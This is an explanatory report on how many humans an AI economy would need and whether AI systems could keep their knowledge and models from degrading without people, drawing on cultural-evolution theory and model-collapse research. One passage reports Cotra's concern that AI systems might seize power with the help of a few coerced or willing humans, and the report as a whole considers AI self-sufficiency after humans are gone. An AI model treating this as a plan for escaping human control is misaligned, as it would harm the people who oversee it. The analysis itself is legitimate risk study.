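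Cotra and Lee disagreed widely about how many people an AI civilisation would need. Cotra thought it plausible that one of reasonable size would need millions of robots but only thousands of people, who would do small remaining jobs, like the workers who still pick things up and put them down in an almost fully automated factory. Lee first said tens of millions. When Cotra pressed him, he said he did not know whether the number was in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions, but that it was certainly more than thousands.

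Lee's reason is that the leftover tasks are scattered, so whoever does the last 1% of the work at a mine in Chile cannot also repair a cable on another continent. Suppose 100,000 sites each need one hour of human work a week. If all the work were in one place, 2,500 people working 40-hour weeks could do it. If every site needed its own person on call, it would take at least 100,000 people, most of whom would be idle most of the time. Cotra's estimate is closer to the first figure, and Lee's reasoning leads to the second.

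General-purpose robots would weaken Lee's argument because they could do the last 1% at many sites, so no one would need to be stationed there. A machine economy could also provide fewer kinds of goods and services than ours. Lee counts the many products of a modern civilisation, but Binder points out that fast industrial growth does not require AI to replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. But even a few thousand workers would need food, shelter, medicine and eventually successors. Unless robots provided for them, the economy would need more people than those workers.

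Lee's "tens of millions" is close to Cotra's guess of how many people the present AI population needs. Lee expects companies to automate most of each job and then expand production, so the same number of people might support a far larger industry. Cotra wants someone to track how many people are needed over time, because AI systems might seize power. Once a few thousand or a few hundred people were enough, AI systems might need only a small group of people they had coerced or who had willingly sided with them.

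### Yamakawa's estimate of a century or more

Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, tried to estimate how much difference human help would make. He listed 21 "self-sustaining technologies" in five domains: maintaining and copying hardware, managing energy and other resources, recognition and sensing, learning and adaptation, and communication and cooperation. The list includes self-repair, spare parts and the ability to replicate.

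He then asked language models to rate how hard each technology would be to achieve, on a scale from 1 to 5 in steps of a half. Level 1 meant a few months to several years, Level 3 a few decades, Level 4 several decades to a century, and Level 5 possibly more than a century. The models gave separate ratings for AI with full human support, with remote support, and with no support, either on Earth or in space. For the space case, he assumed people had already solved the basic problems of building a facility there. He repeated the exercise to get five runs, using versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and four of them broadly agreed.

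| Human support | Result in the four runs that agreed |
|---|---|
| Full support | Several decades, with ethical abilities slower |
| Remote support | Just under a century for many technologies |
| None, on Earth | Two runs: a century or more for many technologies. Two runs: several decades to a century for all except self-replication and ethics |
| None, in space | More than a century |

Yamakawa concluded that full self-sustainability without human support would probably take more than 100 years from the current level of technology, mainly because of the hardware, and that human help could shorten this considerably. One of the hardest items was judgement according to human ethics, which was rated 5 in the cases without people. A machine society that had outlived humanity could arguably do without that ability, so the rating is weak evidence of whether the machines could survive.

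These figures are weak evidence because language models produced them without measurements or an engineering model. ChatGPT also helped compile the list of technologies, and the version used in the earliest run had a knowledge cutoff of September 2021. The problem is clearest in the fifth run, when Yamakawa asked Gemini the question again in a similar way and the order reversed, making AI alone in space the easiest case. Most technologies in that case scored 2.5, which he took to mean self-sufficiency within a few decades.

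Yamakawa warns against trusting the ratings too much, but adds that human forecasts often lack clear reasoning too. He also thinks the models did not account for how quickly AI systems might improve their own learning methods, which they can research without physical experiments. Faster progress in that research would shorten the estimates for software, but he expects hardware research to speed up less, because faster computers do not make physical experiments run faster.

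## How human groups accumulate and lose knowledge

Whether a population keeps its knowledge depends partly on how its members learn from one another. Anthropologists have recorded groups that lost useful skills and did without them for generations, and some have tried to explain these losses mathematically. Their theory is about people, but the factors it relies on (how well learners copy, how much they vary and how many there are) also apply to AI systems.

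### Skills that disappeared

People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, when a land bridge joined it to Australia. Rising seas covered the bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, isolating the islanders until Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) puts the Tasmanian toolkit when they arrived at about 24 items. Aboriginal groups on the mainland, 200 km away, had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

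Some of the difference seems to come from loss. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, layers from 7,000 years ago hold three stone tools for every bone tool. By 4,000 years ago the ratio was 15 to 1, and there are no more bone tools after about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites at around the same time, although one archaeologist thinks they came from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case the islanders may never have fished. Meanwhile, stone tools became slightly finer, so an explanation has to account for why some skills declined while others improved.

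Like the Tasmanians, some Pacific islanders lost useful skills. In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers described the Torres Islands, whose people must have arrived in seaworthy canoes but by his time had only flimsy bamboo rafts. Their neighbours in the Banks Islands had also lost canoe-building and were slowly relearning it.

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland lost skills much faster. In the usual account, an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people, who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fish spears. The survivors went without these tools for about forty years, until Inuit from the Baffin Island area arrived and retaught the skills. The Polar Inuit had no external record, meaning knowledge stored outside any one person in a form a newcomer can read and use.

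### A model of gradual loss

An epidemic explains a sudden loss of knowledge, but no comparable event explains Tasmania's slow loss. In Henrich's model, a group can lose a skill even when everyone tries to learn it from the best teacher available.

Suppose N people practise a skill, such as making nets. Every learner in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, because watching an expert reveals only part of what the expert knows, but a few do better through luck or a successful experiment. The generation after that copies the best of these learners.

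Two numbers describe the copying. Alpha (α) is how far the most common result falls below the expert's level, and beta (β) is how widely the results spread. A skill that is hard to imitate, and that everyone gets wrong in the same way, has a large α and a small β. If people get it wrong in very different ways, β is large as well. The results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The average skill of the group then changes in each generation by

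−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula combines a gain and a loss. Learners gain by copying the best person instead of an average one, and with this distribution the best of N people exceeds the average by about β ln N. They lose skill in the copying itself. The most common copy falls short by α, but the long upper tail raises the average copy by 0.577β, so the average loss is α − 0.577β. Subtracting the loss from the gain produces the formula.

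Skill holds steady when the two are equal, which happens at a group size of e^(α/β − 0.577). Below that size, skill declines. The table shows the results for several values, with skill in arbitrary units.

| α | β | Group size needed | Change per generation, 100 learners | Change per generation, 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 616 | −1.82 | +0.48 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 19 | +1.68 | +3.98 |
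| 3.5 | 0.5 | 616 | −0.91 | +0.24 |
| 0.07 | 0.01 | 616 | −0.018 | +0.005 |

Halving α cuts the minimum group size from 616 people to 19. Halving β as well brings it back to 616, because the minimum depends only on the ratio of α to β. Variation among learners helps the group because an unusual result may be better than the expert's.

Henrich's later paper, *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006), gives an example with archers. A grandmaster who scores 150 trains a class of 1,000 novices, and a typical graduate scores about 30. The best graduate becomes the next grandmaster. With α at 120 and β at 20, two or three graduates should beat their teacher, and the new grandmaster should score about 180. With a class of 10 instead, the best graduate scores about 88, and the best graduate of the next class scores about 25. The archers' talent and the quality of teaching are unchanged,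 but the class is too small for anyone to be likely to match the teacher.

In the model, some skills can also improve while others decline. A group of 4,000 learners can maintain any skill whose α is less than about 8.9 times its β, but for a group of 1,000 the limit is about 7.5 times. If isolation cut the pool from 4,000 to 1,000, skills between those limits would start to decline, while easier ones, perhaps including stone tools, would keep improving, but more slowly. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 relevant learners, based on a population of about 4,000 and allowing for children and the division of work between men and women. But nobody had measured α or β for any of the tools, so he could not show that the lost skills fell in the range the model requires.

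### The dispute over Tasmania

Some archaeologists think Tasmanians gave up tools and foods that were no longer worth the effort. Hunting seals and mutton birds might have yielded more food for the effort than fishing, and grease and ochre might have kept people warmer than clothes. Henrich replies by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, which is colder but has similar food. People there fished, sewed robes from skins, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. Their population was at least twice Tasmania's, and they kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

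A small group could also lose a skill by chance, for instance if the few people who made barbed spears had no pupils. Henrich doubts that this explains Tasmania, because chance would not remove mainly the most complex skills, and somebody would have reinvented the useful ones over thousands of years. In his model, an inventor may rediscover a good technique, but it fades again because later learners copy it badly.

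In 2006 the anthropologist Dwight Read objected that nobody can find and copy the best person on an entire island, and proposed that climate explained differences in toolkits. Henrich answered that learners with worse teachers would lose skills even sooner. To check the effect of climate, he scored toolkits by the number of parts in a group's most complex tools. A measure of temperature accounted for half of the variation between groups. It predicted a score of 27.4 for Tasmania, which scored 7. The Tiwi, who lived on two islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland, scored 6 against a prediction of 14.6. The people of Groote Eylandt, an island with the same climate and more contact, scored close to the prediction for them.

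This pattern fits the theory, but it is based on only a few islands and on a measure he chose after reading the criticism. The Andaman Islanders, in the Indian Ocean, scored well above the level predicted for them. He suggests that contact with Asia might explain this, but admits that the historical hints of it are "not much to go on".

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) raised a stronger challenge in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They accept only one definite loss in Tasmania, that of bone points, which people made by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians later wove baskets and built waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, all of which were harder to make. If so, the islanders lost an easy skill and kept difficult ones, the opposite of what the model predicts. Henrich disagrees about the boats, describing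 them as crude rafts that women often had to pull while swimming beside them.

Six months later, nine researchers, including Henrich and Boyd, replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on this one case. That may be right, but they did not answer the objection about bone points. Tasmania is therefore a useful illustration of the model but weak evidence for it.

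The mathematical dispute is about whom learners copy. In simulations from Vaesen's *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), group size had no link to skill when learners copied the most common behaviour. Vaesen and colleagues got the same result when children copied only their parents, which they say is the main way people learn in small societies. Henrich and colleagues reply that children usually learn first from their parents and later from someone more skilled if they can find one. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, say they learned most skills from a parent, but young men also learn from great elephant hunters.

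The reply is more convincing on this point, because a small amount of selective copying is enough to make group size matter. Henrich had already worked out a version of his model in which only some learners copy the expert and the rest copy their parents. Skill then changes more slowly, but the group-size threshold stays the same. This assumes that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average. If they lose as much as everyone else, the threshold applies roughly to the number of people who copy the expert, so a group in which half do so would need to be about twice as large.

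Field studies have not settled the question. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. But in the 2016 critique, which Collard co-wrote, Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation, such as the risk of food shortages, and only two of them supported the link. Even those two results might reflect specialisation, since a larger society can support full-time blacksmiths and carpenters, who have more time to practise.

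Henrich and colleagues object that most of these studies counted the people in each group, whereas N in the model is the number of people who learn from one another. A band of 50 that trades ideas with its neighbours may belong to a pool of thousands. This is a fair reading of the model, but it makes the theory hard to test on historical groups, because anyone can explain away a small group with complex tools by supposing that it had more contact. Even so, *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution, the descendant process* (2025), a modelling paper, notes that researchers often attribute the sudden loss of complex technologies to shrinking populations or broken social networks.

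### Tests in the laboratory

Experimenters can control who learns from whom, so they don't have to guess how much contact a group had. In some studies, volunteers form a chain in which each generation learns from the one before. In others, a fixed group works on a problem over many rounds. Tasks have included tying knots, solving jigsaw puzzles and building virtual totem poles. Henrich and colleagues report that larger groups consistently developed better skills and products, and that teams led by Maxime Derex and Michael Muthukrishna also found small groups more likely to lose what they knew. Derex and Muthukrishna both signed Henrich and colleagues' reply, so this summary comes from interested parties, though several independent teams ran the experiments.

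In 2010, Caldwell and Millen found no effect of group size. Henrich and colleagues think the task was probably too easy. That would fit the model, in which a group of any size can maintain a skill with a small α. The explanation is plausible, but anyone who uses it needs to show in advance which tasks are hard enough for group size to matter.

*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports a later experiment that produced the reverse of the expected result. Participants made paper planes after learning from one, two or four people in the previous generation. Flight distances improved over the generations only among participants who learned from one person, even though the others had better planes available to copy. An exploratory analysis suggested that the extra planes overloaded participants' memory and made it harder to pick out what to copy. Those who learned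 from one person improved about as much as people who practised alone, so trial and error may account for most of their improvement.

Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) caution in *Reply to Martens* that their paper-plane experiment does not show that larger populations never help, only that other conditions may be necessary. One likely condition is that learners can identify and absorb the best example. The model assumes this condition is met, but it seems not to have been met in the experiment.

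Too much contact between groups can also reduce how much knowledge they accumulate. Derex and Robert Boyd reported in 2016 that partly connected groups accumulated more than fully connected ones. When everyone sees everyone else's work, a group may settle early on one approach, while subgroups that work apart can find different solutions and later combine them. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* presents a mathematical model in which populations invent separately and migrants bring the inventions together. In this model, small changes in population size have disproportionately large effects on a population's number of skills, because a new invention can combine with many existing ones.

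### What the model implies for AI systems

Henrich wrote about people, so applying his formula to AI systems is an inference, and nobody has tested it on a society of them living without humans. In the simplest case, a file of weights is copied exactly. α and β are then both zero, so copying alone neither raises nor lowers skill, however many copies there are. A skill stored in weights would therefore not fade over the generations the way bone tools may have in Tasmania.

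Agents have to pass on skills they learn at work, such as how to fix an unusual pump with a robot, through notes or further training, and both can lose detail. The last row of the table shows the effect of nearly perfect copying if it shrank α and β together. A group of 100 would still be below the threshold and would still lose skill, but 100 times more slowly than in the first row.

AI systems could also reduce α while keeping β large, which people cannot do. They could copy the best agent exactly, have each copy try a different change, and keep whichever worked best. With α near zero, even a very small population would improve. But they would need an external check to identify the best result. A compiler may provide one in seconds, but finding out which repair makes a pump last longest could take years.

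A large number of identical copies may help less than it appears to. The ln N in the formula is correct only if learners' results vary independently, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If a million copies produce only a hundred different attempts, the positive part of the formula is about 5.2β instead of 14.4β. Developers could increase the variety by giving copies different training, tools or instructions, or by letting some groups work apart for a while, as in the experiments with partly connected groups.

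Additional attempts bring diminishing returns even when they are independent. In Henrich's model, going from a thousand learners to a million doubles the best learner's lead over the average. If skill instead follows a normal distribution, that lead grows by only about half. These figures apply to improving a single skill. If inventions combine, as in the model with migrants, a larger population might gain much more, provided its members invented different things.

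Exactly copied knowledge can also become false when the world changes. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) applies theories of cultural evolution to language models that learn from earlier models' output. It distinguishes poor copies of facts that are still true from faithful copies of facts that no longer are. Suppose 5% of the facts that a power station's AI systems rely on change each year. If the systems copied perfectly but observed nothing new, fewer than half of those facts would still be true after 14 years. If fresh observations updated a random 5% of the facts each year, about 51% would be true in the long run, according to Le's formula.

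The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 why a population may neglect firsthand observation. In his model, finding something out takes effort but copying it does not. Copying therefore spreads, and more and more people copy outdated information, until the population does no better than one in which everyone learns alone. A machine society could avoid this by assigning some agents to keep measuring and testing, which would require time and equipment.

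### Which causes of loss apply to machines

| Cause | In human groups | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Skills disappear with the people who hold them | Weights survive if another machine has a copy; notes or settings kept in one place may not |
| Copying error | Learners usually fall short of the expert | Does not affect exact copies of files, but can affect lessons that agents pass on through notes or retraining, and retraining may also reduce variety |
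| Small numbers | Few learners means few chances to match the expert | Applies to imperfect learning, and identical copies may count as fewer learners |
| Isolation | A group loses access to other groups' discoveries | Applies between cut-off sites, and to all AI systems if people disappear |
| Disuse | People forget, and learners have nobody to watch | Stored weights do not fade, but later training can overwrite a skill |
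| A changing world | Old methods stop working | Applies even when copies are perfect |

Copying protects only knowledge that AI systems already have, so it would not preserve the unwritten know-how of Lee's chip technician. If such technicians died, AI systems would be in much the same position as the Polar Inuit after the epidemic, but would have no neighbours to teach them.

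## Whether models degrade when retrained without new human data

To keep up with a changing world, AI systems would have to retrain their models, and without people, nearly all new text and code would be synthetic data, meaning data generated by models. Researchers have studied the effects of synthetic data since about 2023, because it was already spreading across the internet. They worry most about model collapse, in which each model learns from the previous model's output and later models lose rare cases, then variety, and finally accuracy.

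### Collapse in a small example

Suppose a program fits a bell curve to the heights of 100 people by calculating the average height and the variance, which is the average squared distance from that average. It then discards the measurements, draws 100 artificial heights from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats the process.

With 100 samples per round, the expected variance falls by 1% each round, because the program measures spread around the samples' own average, and the samples lie slightly closer to that average than to the true centre of the curve. With n samples, each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n, so 100 rounds of 100 samples leave 0.99^100 of the original, or about 37%. A few unusually wide curves pull up this average, and a typical run would keep only about 13%. The textbook correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance,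 would keep the expected variance constant, but the typical run would still narrow.

The centre moves too, because each new average differs slightly from the previous one. After 100 rounds it has typically shifted by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation, the square root of the variance and the usual measure of a curve's width. Each round adds only a small error, but the errors build up because no real height data enters the loop to correct them.

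Unusual heights are affected most. At the start, about one draw in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the average. Once the variance has fallen to 37% of its starting value, fewer than one draw in a million lies that far out, even if the average hasn't changed.

Larger samples slow the loss. With 10,000 heights a round, the expected variance would fall by only 1% over 100 rounds. If the program started with 100 heights and doubled the number each round, the expected variance would never fall by more than about 2%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse to this gradual loss of information about the real data. It shows that samples must grow from round to round to prevent collapse, and grow faster if the fitting method is biased.

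Words can disappear in a similar way. Suppose a model ends a certain sentence with "pump" 90% of the time and "valve" 10% of the time, and each new model learns these shares from a limited sample of the previous model's sentences. The shares drift at random until one word disappears for good. "Pump" survives in 90% of runs and "valve" in the rest. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes this as the final state of a language model that trains only on its own output.

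Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* that variance usually shrinks too slowly to matter in practice, but that other damage comes sooner. They repeatedly retrained an image generator on its own pictures, starting from sets of up to 32,768 small photographs. With the largest set, the model produced new images in the early rounds, but several rounds later it could only copy pictures from its training set. The pictures had bunched into many tight clusters, although their overall range had hardly changed. With only 1,024 photographs, the model started copying in the first round.

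Collapse can also go unnoticed in rare categories. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained a generator of clothing images on a mixture of real pictures and slightly distorted synthetic ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share. The distortion had caused the classifier to label other items as bags and had made the real bags less typical. If AI systems counted how many repair reports they had on each kind of machine, the totals might likewise stay normal while the reports got worse.

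### Whether keeping the old data prevents collapse

*The Curse of Recursion* (2023, revised 2024), by Shumailov and colleagues, is the best-known early account of collapse in language models. The researchers retrained simple statistical models and a small language model, OPT, on the models' own output. Errors built up over the generations and rare events disappeared, and the researchers concluded that developers would need to keep adding fresh human data.

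In the harshest versions of these early experiments, as in the bell-curve example, researchers discarded the old data before each new round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the old data is kept. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size. In one series, they trained the next model only on the new stories, and in another, on the new stories and all the earlier ones.

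When the new stories replaced the old, error on unseen text rose with every generation for models of every size. By the eighth generation, the largest model was producing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the new stories were added to the old, error stayed level or fell. To test whether the larger training sets explained the difference, the team replaced the old stories but had each model write more new ones, so that the sets grew as fast as they did when stories accumulated. Performance still declined, though more slowly.

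GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "original" data in this experiment came from AI models. The accumulating series held steady because each model could go back to a fixed collection, even though no person had written it.

A simple statistical model shows why keeping the old data helps. Suppose each generation fits a formula to data from the previous generation's formula and makes a small random error. If new data replace the old, each error carries over in full and the squared errors add up. If data accumulate, the new data in generation *i* are 1/*i* of the total, so they shift the formula by 1/*i* as much and add 1/*i*² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds about 1.645. The table shows the resulting error relative to that of the first model, assuming large data sets.

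| Generations | Replace old data | Replace with ever larger synthetic sets | Keep everything (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Accumulating data might still only delay collapse in more complicated models, and one of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own experiments suggests this. They trained image models on 200,000 photographs of faces. Error rose with each generation even when the data accumulated, though much more slowly than when new images replaced old ones. The generated faces still varied in major ways but lost details such as glasses. They also mention an earlier study in which a different image model, trained on far less data, got worse quickly even though its data accumulated.

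*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) examines models fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the settings that make the training data most probable. Such models can avoid collapse when data accumulates if they meet certain mathematical conditions, but others collapse severely even when data accumulates.

Dohmatob and colleagues make a more pessimistic claim, reported in *Context Collapse* (2026), that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. If so, an archive of human text would be of limited use once synthetic text was added to the training set. *Position* (2025) disputes the general conclusion that real data must remain a fixed share of the total. When synthetic data are added and the real data are kept, the real share falls towards zero, but error stays bounded in the models that researchers have analysed. A fixed share of real data is enough to prevent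 collapse, but it is not always necessary.

Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a model as collapsed if its error keeps growing from one generation to the next. Other researchers use the term when a model does much worse than it would have done with the same amount of real data. A series of models whose error levelled off at 1.6 times the original would not count as collapsed under the first definition, but might under the second.

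For AI systems on their own, whether error keeps growing is the more useful standard. How much better they would have done with new human text would matter little, because they could not get any. Their abilities would need to stop declining while they could still run the power supply. The accumulation results are encouraging on this point, but the language models were small, wrote only simple stories, and went through only a few generations.

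### What would stop if people disappeared

Books, manuals and code would survive as long as AI systems kept copying them to working disks. Experimenters choose to replace old data with new, but nothing would force AI systems to do so. AI systems could also separate human from synthetic material more easily than developers can today. Xie and Hu describe watermarks, hidden marks that let software recognise a model's output and filter it out. After the last person died, a document's date would be enough to identify it as synthetic, though material from the years just before would still be a mixture of both.

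Training on all the accumulated data takes more computing with each generation. If every generation added as much text as the original archive contained, then after 99 rounds the archive would be 1% of the data, and a training run would need about 100 times as much computing as the first. Shi and colleagues describe a practical compromise, which is to train on a fixed-size sample of the whole collection. They report that models trained this way still drifted towards copying, but that selecting images that differed more from one another slowed the drift. AI systems could also keep the whole original archive and discard most of the synthetic text, which would limit both the computing needed and the risk of degradation.

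The supply of new human text would end, but new data about the world could still come in. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that in the usual experiments, all the synthetic data ultimately come from one fixed batch of real data. It considers what happens if developers instead collect new real data in every round and mix them with the synthetic data. In that case, collapse does not occur if the new data carry enough weight in training.

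In this research, "real" data means data drawn from whatever the model is supposed to represent, so a person does not have to produce it. For a model that predicts when bearings will fail, a record of which bearings failed last month is real data. AI systems with sensors and robots could go on collecting such records.

In a society of AI systems, many models would also learn from one another. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, worked out when this leads to collapse. They draw an arrow from each model to every model that learns from it. One of their diagrams has six models, here called A to F:

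| Model | Learns from | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Nothing (they never retrain) | Stay as they are |
| C | A and B | Stays accurate |
| D | Only itself | Collapses |
| E | B and D | Collapses |
| F | Only C | Stays accurate |

F sees only synthetic data but stays accurate because its information comes indirectly from stable sources. E learns partly from B but still collapses because D's growing errors also reach it. A model therefore avoids collapse only if it is connected to a stable source and does not learn from models without such a connection.

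A stable source can be natural data or a trained model that nobody updates. A stored copy of a present-day model could therefore help keep its successors from drifting, as GPT-written stories did in the accumulation experiment. The proof assumes that every model is trained to learn the same target and that the target never changes. So an archive or a frozen model could prevent collapse, but it would not keep knowledge up to date, as in Le's example of the power station.

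### Code models that reviewed their own work

Software seems a good candidate for safe self-training, because programs are easy to generate and to check automatically. Song, Cai and Zhao tested how much the kind of check matters in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (June 2026). They were concerned that AI tools already write code faster than people can review it, and that AI systems increasingly review it instead. If future models learn from that code, AI output will enter training with no outside check.

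The team used four code-writing models with between 1.1 and 7 billion weights. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on the selection for 3,000 steps. The next round began with the retrained model. They compared five ways of choosing the programs:

- No review: the model trained on whatever it wrote.
- Compile check: a program passed if Python could translate it into runnable form.
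- Length and repetition: a program passed if it was long enough and did not repeat itself too much.
- Self-review by familiarity: the model wrote 20,000 programs and kept the quarter that it found least surprising, meaning those to which it gave the highest probability.
- Self-review by rating: the model again wrote 20,000 and kept the quarter for which it most favoured the word "good" over "bad".

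The compile check and the length rule are external checks. The table shows the percentage of short Python problems that each model solved in a single attempt, before the experiment and after five rounds. The first figure in each cell is for the HumanEval+ problem set and the second is for MBPP+.

| Model | Start | No review | Compile check | Length and repetition | Self-review: familiarity | Self-review: rating |
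|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1 billion) | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 6.1 / 6.9 | 6.1 / 3.2 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion) | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 8.5 / 9.8 | 8.5 / 10.1 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| StarCoder2 (3 billion) | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 8.5 / 7.4 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 8.5 / 11.4 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Code Llama (7 billion) | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 11.0 / 13.2 | 13.4 / 17.5 | 15.9 / 14.8 |

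All 40 final scores were lower than the starting scores, and most had fallen by more than half. On a set of harder competition problems, Qwen2.5-Coder's score fell from 23.8% to less than 1% with every method the team used.

No method was best overall. Self-review by rating gave the highest HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. On MBPP+, an external check did best for two models and skipping review did best for the other two. Song and colleagues conclude that stable self-training needs external checks, but these scores alone do not justify preferring the checks they used.

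Song and colleagues argue against self-review mainly on the basis of how it works. A model that trains on the programs it rates highest becomes more likely to write similar ones, and the retrained model then does the next review. Earlier research had found that language models tend to give higher ratings to text in their own style. Song and colleagues use the term "rubber stamp" for a reviewer that eventually gives the same score to everything the writer is likely to produce. They prove that review then has no effect, and the model might as well train on all its output.

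There is some direct evidence that this happened. In the fifth round for Qwen2.5-Coder, 32.0% of the programs that passed self-review also passed a test of whether they would run, compared with 33.4% of the programs in the version with no review. Picking the model's favourites from 20,000 candidates produced no larger a share of working programs than keeping everything it wrote. According to the paper's summary, approval scores also rose as correctness fell, but the detailed results do not include those scores. The share of programs approved could not have risen, because the rating filter always kept a quarter.

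The external checks failed because neither tested whether a program gave the right answer. A program that adds two numbers when it should multiply them will still compile, and it may also be neat and long enough. The compile check raised the share of Qwen2.5-Coder's selected programs that passed the running test to 89.8%, but that test was lenient. In a separate sample of 500 programs from a run with the compile check, about 11% finished without an error. Another 78% stopped because they could not load a library, and the team counted them as passes. The models were therefore training on thousands of tidy programs that often did the wrong thing.

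The set-up was also harsh because the models trained only on newly generated programs, without an archive of human code to stabilize them. In one test, Song and colleagues added 250 fresh, verified programs to each round, about 5% of the total. The model ended at 18% of its starting score, compared with 25% with a filter but no fresh programs and 36% with no filter.

Chance seems to have had a large effect on these results, so they don't show that fresh data are harmful. In another test, the researchers reversed some of the compile check's decisions at random. Reversing 5% of them cut the final HumanEval score from 23% of its starting level to 4%, but reversing 20% left it at 26%. The researchers infer that results are sensitive to how well a check is calibrated, but ordinary variation between runs is at least as plausible, since most comparisons rest on one run. HumanEval+ also has only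 164 problems, so StarCoder2's lead of 12.2% to 10.4% under self-review amounts to about three problems.

Much of the damage also came too early to be a gradual build-up of errors. Qwen2.5-Coder's MBPP+ score fell from 58.2% to 4.5% after one round with the compile check, then rose to 12.7% by the fifth round. Repeated training on a small, narrow set of programs may have harmed the models regardless of whether humans or models wrote the programs. A run that used 5,000 human-written programs in the same way would have shown how much of the fall was due to synthetic data, but the researchers report no such run.

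### What a better check could do

The experiment provides little evidence about checks that test for correct answers, but theoretical work suggests such checks could work much better. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a simple model that has learned from a limited amount of real data. The model generates answers with random noise added, and a perfect checker accepts those within a set distance of the truth. The model then retrains on the accepted answers without new real data.

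If the checker is strict enough relative to the noise, and enough answers still pass, each round of full retraining shrinks the model's original error by a constant factor. If the factor were one half, less than 0.1% of the error would remain after ten rounds. The model improves even though it wrote all its own training data. Each acceptance or rejection carries some information about the world, which takes the place of new data even though the checker never gives the model the right answer.

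The noise is useful because if a model only repeated its best guesses, the check would mainly approve what the model had already learned. Random variation brings some answers closer to the truth than the model's best guess, and the check selects those. Too much noise makes the results worse, and so can a check that is too strict, because it leaves few examples to train on. When developers retrain only some of a model's weights, making the check stricter can reduce error at first and then increase it.

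Real checks are less reliable than the one in this theory. In experiments with math problems, *Spend Wisely* (2025) used a scoring system to discard poor synthetic answers. When every round used the same number of answers, the model improved and then got worse. When the number grew each round, performance generally kept rising, though it sometimes fell after very long training. This agrees with the bell-curve example, in which larger samples preserved more of the original information.

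AI systems without people would therefore keep their abilities more easily in some fields than in others. A proof checker or a program test with known answers comes close to Sheen and Zhou's ideal, so models might hold their level or improve in fields that have such checks. Reinforcement learning based on these checks might even produce new results. Long-term maintenance has no such quick test, so AI systems would have to rely on archived experience and slow observation. If they let a model judge its own plans instead, they would risk creating the rubber stamp that Song and colleagues describe.

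### Forgetting and the loss of the ability to learn

Unlike collapse, which comes from the training data, catastrophic forgetting can harm a network even when all its data are accurate. Xie and Hu describe it as a model overwriting what it learned for earlier tasks when it learns a new one. A model retrained on wind turbines might get worse at repairing gas turbines, because training adjusts weights that both skills use and the new data contain nothing that would preserve the old skill.

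Their review describes three kinds of remedy. Developers can mix examples of old tasks into the new training, penalise changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, or give the network extra capacity for new ones. Mixing in old examples requires an archive, which AI systems would need anyway to prevent model collapse. Penalties protect old skills but make new ones harder to learn, and extra capacity needs more chips, which would be scarce if chip production had fallen.

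Saved copies of the weights limit the damage from both forgetting and collapse, because anyone with an earlier copy could load it and start again. Xie and Hu write that researchers generally regard collapse as irreversible, which may be true of the collapsed model itself. AI systems would need to notice the decline before they could go back to an earlier copy, so they would have to keep tests of rare and difficult skills and run them after each round of training. They could also keep using an old model for the jobs it still did best.

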